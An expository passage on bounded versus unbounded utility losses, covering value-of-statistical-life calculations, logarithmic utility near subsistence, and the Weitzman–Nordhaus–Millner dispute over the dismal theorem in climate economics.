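An unlimited loss is most plausible for attributes that people need to stay alive, such as food. But starvation ends in death, and a further drop in food can't harm someone who has already died. If people regard their own death as a finite loss, that limits how much they can lose through hunger, apart from the suffering before they die.

People often accept small risks of death, for instance by taking dangerous jobs that pay slightly more. Economists use such choices to estimate the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 10,000 people facing a one-in-10,000 risk of death would each pay $1,370 to remove it.

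Suppose one of them has 40 years left to live and spends $70,000 a year. Assume that utility in each year is logarithmic, and ignore interest and discounting. Let m be the yearly spending at which living is no better than being dead. Death then costs 40 · ln(70,000/m) units of utility, and a dollar is worth 1/70,000 of a unit. Accepting $1,370 for a one-in-10,000 risk means that

(1/10,000) · 40 · ln(70,000/m) = 1,370/70,000.

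The solution is an m of about $525 a year and a loss of 196 units, which is very large but finite.

The loss from death can be finite even though many people would refuse any sum of money for certain death. The table shows why, using the smallest payment, spread over the 40 years, that the same person would accept at higher risks.

| risk of death | smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,370 |
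| 1 in 100 | $142,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $370 million |
| 9 in 10 | more than 10^25 dollars |

No one has 10^25 dollars to offer, so this person turns down every real offer to take a 90 percent risk of death, even though death lowers their utility by only 196 units.

The example also counts against extending the logarithm to very low spending. The extended curve implies that living on less than $525 a year is worse than being dead, and worse without limit as spending nears zero. Yet some of the world's poorest people live on about that much and want to go on living. A curve that describes how an American trades money against small risks therefore becomes inaccurate at some lower level of spending.

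Suffering can make a life worse than death, so utility can fall below its value at death. Health economists have asked people about such states. In Paul Dolan's 1997 values for Britain, full health is 1, death is 0 and the worst state in the questionnaire, which combines confinement to bed with extreme pain, is −0.594. That figure depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the raw answers, which could go as low as −39, so that none could fall below −1. The interviews show that people consider some states worse than death, but they don't reliably measure how much worse.

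### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The fullest dispute about utility near zero was in climate economics, over Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" about extreme disasters. Weitzman considers how much consumption people should give up today for one sure extra unit in about two centuries. If today's consumption is 1 and C is future consumption after climate damage, then under CRRA utility and without discounting, that amount is the expected marginal utility, which is the average of C^(−γ).

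If ln C follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a known standard deviation s, this average is e^(γ²s²/2), which is 7.4 when γ = 2 and s = 1. Disasters hardly affect it, because the probabilities in a normal distribution shrink faster than marginal utility grows.

But people don't know s and have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Weitzman averages over the possible values of s and gets a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more probable. The table shows marginal utility weighted by the probability density of ln C at three low levels of consumption, for γ = 2. It compares a normal distribution with a Student-t that has the same centre and scale and ten degrees of freedom (the number that governs how fat the tails are).

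| consumption | marginal utility | weighted by the normal | weighted by the Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 0.000045 | 490 million | 4 × 10^(−14) | 350 |
| 0.000000002 | 2 × 10^17 | 10^(−70) | 120 million |

The terms in the last column grow without limit, so expected marginal utility is infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but expected marginal utility stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

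The theorem holds even for γ = ½, because it concerns expected marginal utility, which can be infinite when every possible loss is limited. If utility is √C, a sure extra 0.01 units adds at most √0.01, or 0.1, to expected utility. People would therefore give up at most 19 percent of today's consumption for it, whatever the probabilities of disaster.

Whether expected utility itself is infinite depends on γ. If ln C has a Student-t distribution, expected utility is minus infinity for every γ above 1, because disasters have a fat tail, and plus infinity for every γ between 0 and 1, because extremely good outcomes have one too. At γ = 1 it is the average of ln C, which is finite here. John Geweke had shown in *A Note on Some Limitations of CRRA Utility* (2001) that the existence of expected CRRA utility is fragile, since it can depend on small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior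 information. No realistic amount of data could distinguish a normal distribution from a Student-t with thousands of degrees of freedom, yet with γ = 2 the first gives a finite expected utility and the second gives minus infinity.

The limit that Weitzman adds to get a finite answer works like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. Suppose people would give up λp of today's consumption to remove a tiny probability p of extinction. With γ = 2, extinction is then exactly as bad as a consumption level of 1/(1 + λ). If no outcome counts as worse than that, expected marginal utility is finite:

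| λ | expected marginal utility, normal | expected marginal utility, Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 61,000 |

How much people value survival (λ) makes no practical difference if the distribution is normal, but if the tails are fat, the result depends mostly on λ, which nobody has measured.

### Nordhaus, Millner and Weitzman's replies

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, answered Weitzman the same year. Nordhaus (2010) says the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on uncertainty and risk aversion. He also objects that CRRA utility can produce extreme results.

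Weitzman (2009) concedes in his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function, cutting off the probability distribution or putting a value on survival. But each remedy replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on obscure details of the remedy. He adds that Nordhaus himself uses CRRA utility, with γ = 2, so if replacing that function changes the results, Nordhaus's own policy advice depends on it too.

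Weitzman's best example concerns how easily wealth makes up for a hotter climate. In Nordhaus's model, warming removes a fraction of consumption. Let D be a number that grows with the square of the warming. With γ = 2, utility is then −(1 + D)/C, or −1/C − D/C, so the harm from warming, D/C, shrinks as people get richer. Weitzman suggests −1/C − D instead, so that wealth doesn't reduce the harm. The two functions are equal today, when C = 1, and if D is 0.02, people would give up about 2 percent of their consumption to avoid the warming. Under Nordhaus's function, that share stays at 2 percent as people get richer. Under Weitzman's, it rises to 17 percent when they are ten times richer and 67 percent when they are a hundred times richer. Weitzman reports that his function implies much stricter limits on emissions, even without any uncertainty. We can't tell which function is right from data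 on mild warming, just as we can't tell from ordinary consumption which utility function is right near zero.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about the probabilities. Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and concluded that there was about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. Nordhaus preferred to treat the studies as repeated observations from a single model, which gives a lower probability of extreme warming. Weitzman replied that even a 2 percent chance of 6.4°C would disturb him. The evidence has since moved somewhat towards Nordhaus's view. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that a doubling would cause between 2 and 5°C of warming.

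Nordhaus also argued that people could change course once they saw a disaster coming. A household that stops its agent when food runs low relies on the same idea. According to Weitzman, the climate responds too slowly for a late change of course to work. About 35 percent of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century and about 20 percent after a thousand years.

Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought that extensions of the theorem could answer the objections about probabilities and policy relevance, but he took the objections to the utility function more seriously. A real catastrophe would kill people, and a function of consumption per head doesn't account for how many survive, so judging such an outcome requires a view about the value of lives as well as consumption.

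Weitzman defends the theorem but doesn't argue that the loss is unlimited. He writes that "we would not pay an infinite amount" to remove the risk of catastrophe, and he treats the infinity as a warning that assumptions about extremes can dominate the calculation. In a later restatement, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to the particular mathematics. The warning also applies when an agent drives an omitted attribute, such as food, close to zero, because the estimated loss then depends mainly on a part of the utility function that nobody has observed.

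### Which attributes could diverge?

Utility that falls without bound is most plausible for food, water, breathable air and warmth. Nobody can live without them, nothing else replaces them, and people who run short will give up almost everything they own for more. The dangerous level of these goods is above zero, so Stone-Geary utility describes preferences for them better than a plain logarithm. People still trade them for other things until they get close to that level. Climbers on the summit of Everest accept air with about a third of the oxygen available at sea level, and some die. The unbounded fall can also describe only the approach to death, because a person who treats death as a finite loss can't lose an unlimited amount by starving unless the suffering beforehand is unlimited.

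Utility that falls without bound near zero isn't plausible for particular products, or for outings, foreign travel and variety in what people watch, since many people choose to go without these and live well. It is therefore less believable that the household's utility is logarithmic in leisure than that it is logarithmic in food. If an agent that knows only about food cancels every outing, the household's life becomes dull. Its members would pay a good deal to have their outings back, but they wouldn't give up all their meals.

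It is harder to say how people value health, friendship and freedom near zero. Hermits choose solitude, but prisoners in long solitary confinement often suffer terribly, so the harm of having almost no company seems to depend on the person and on whether the isolation is voluntary. Very poor health can be worse than death, but surveys have not established how much worse.
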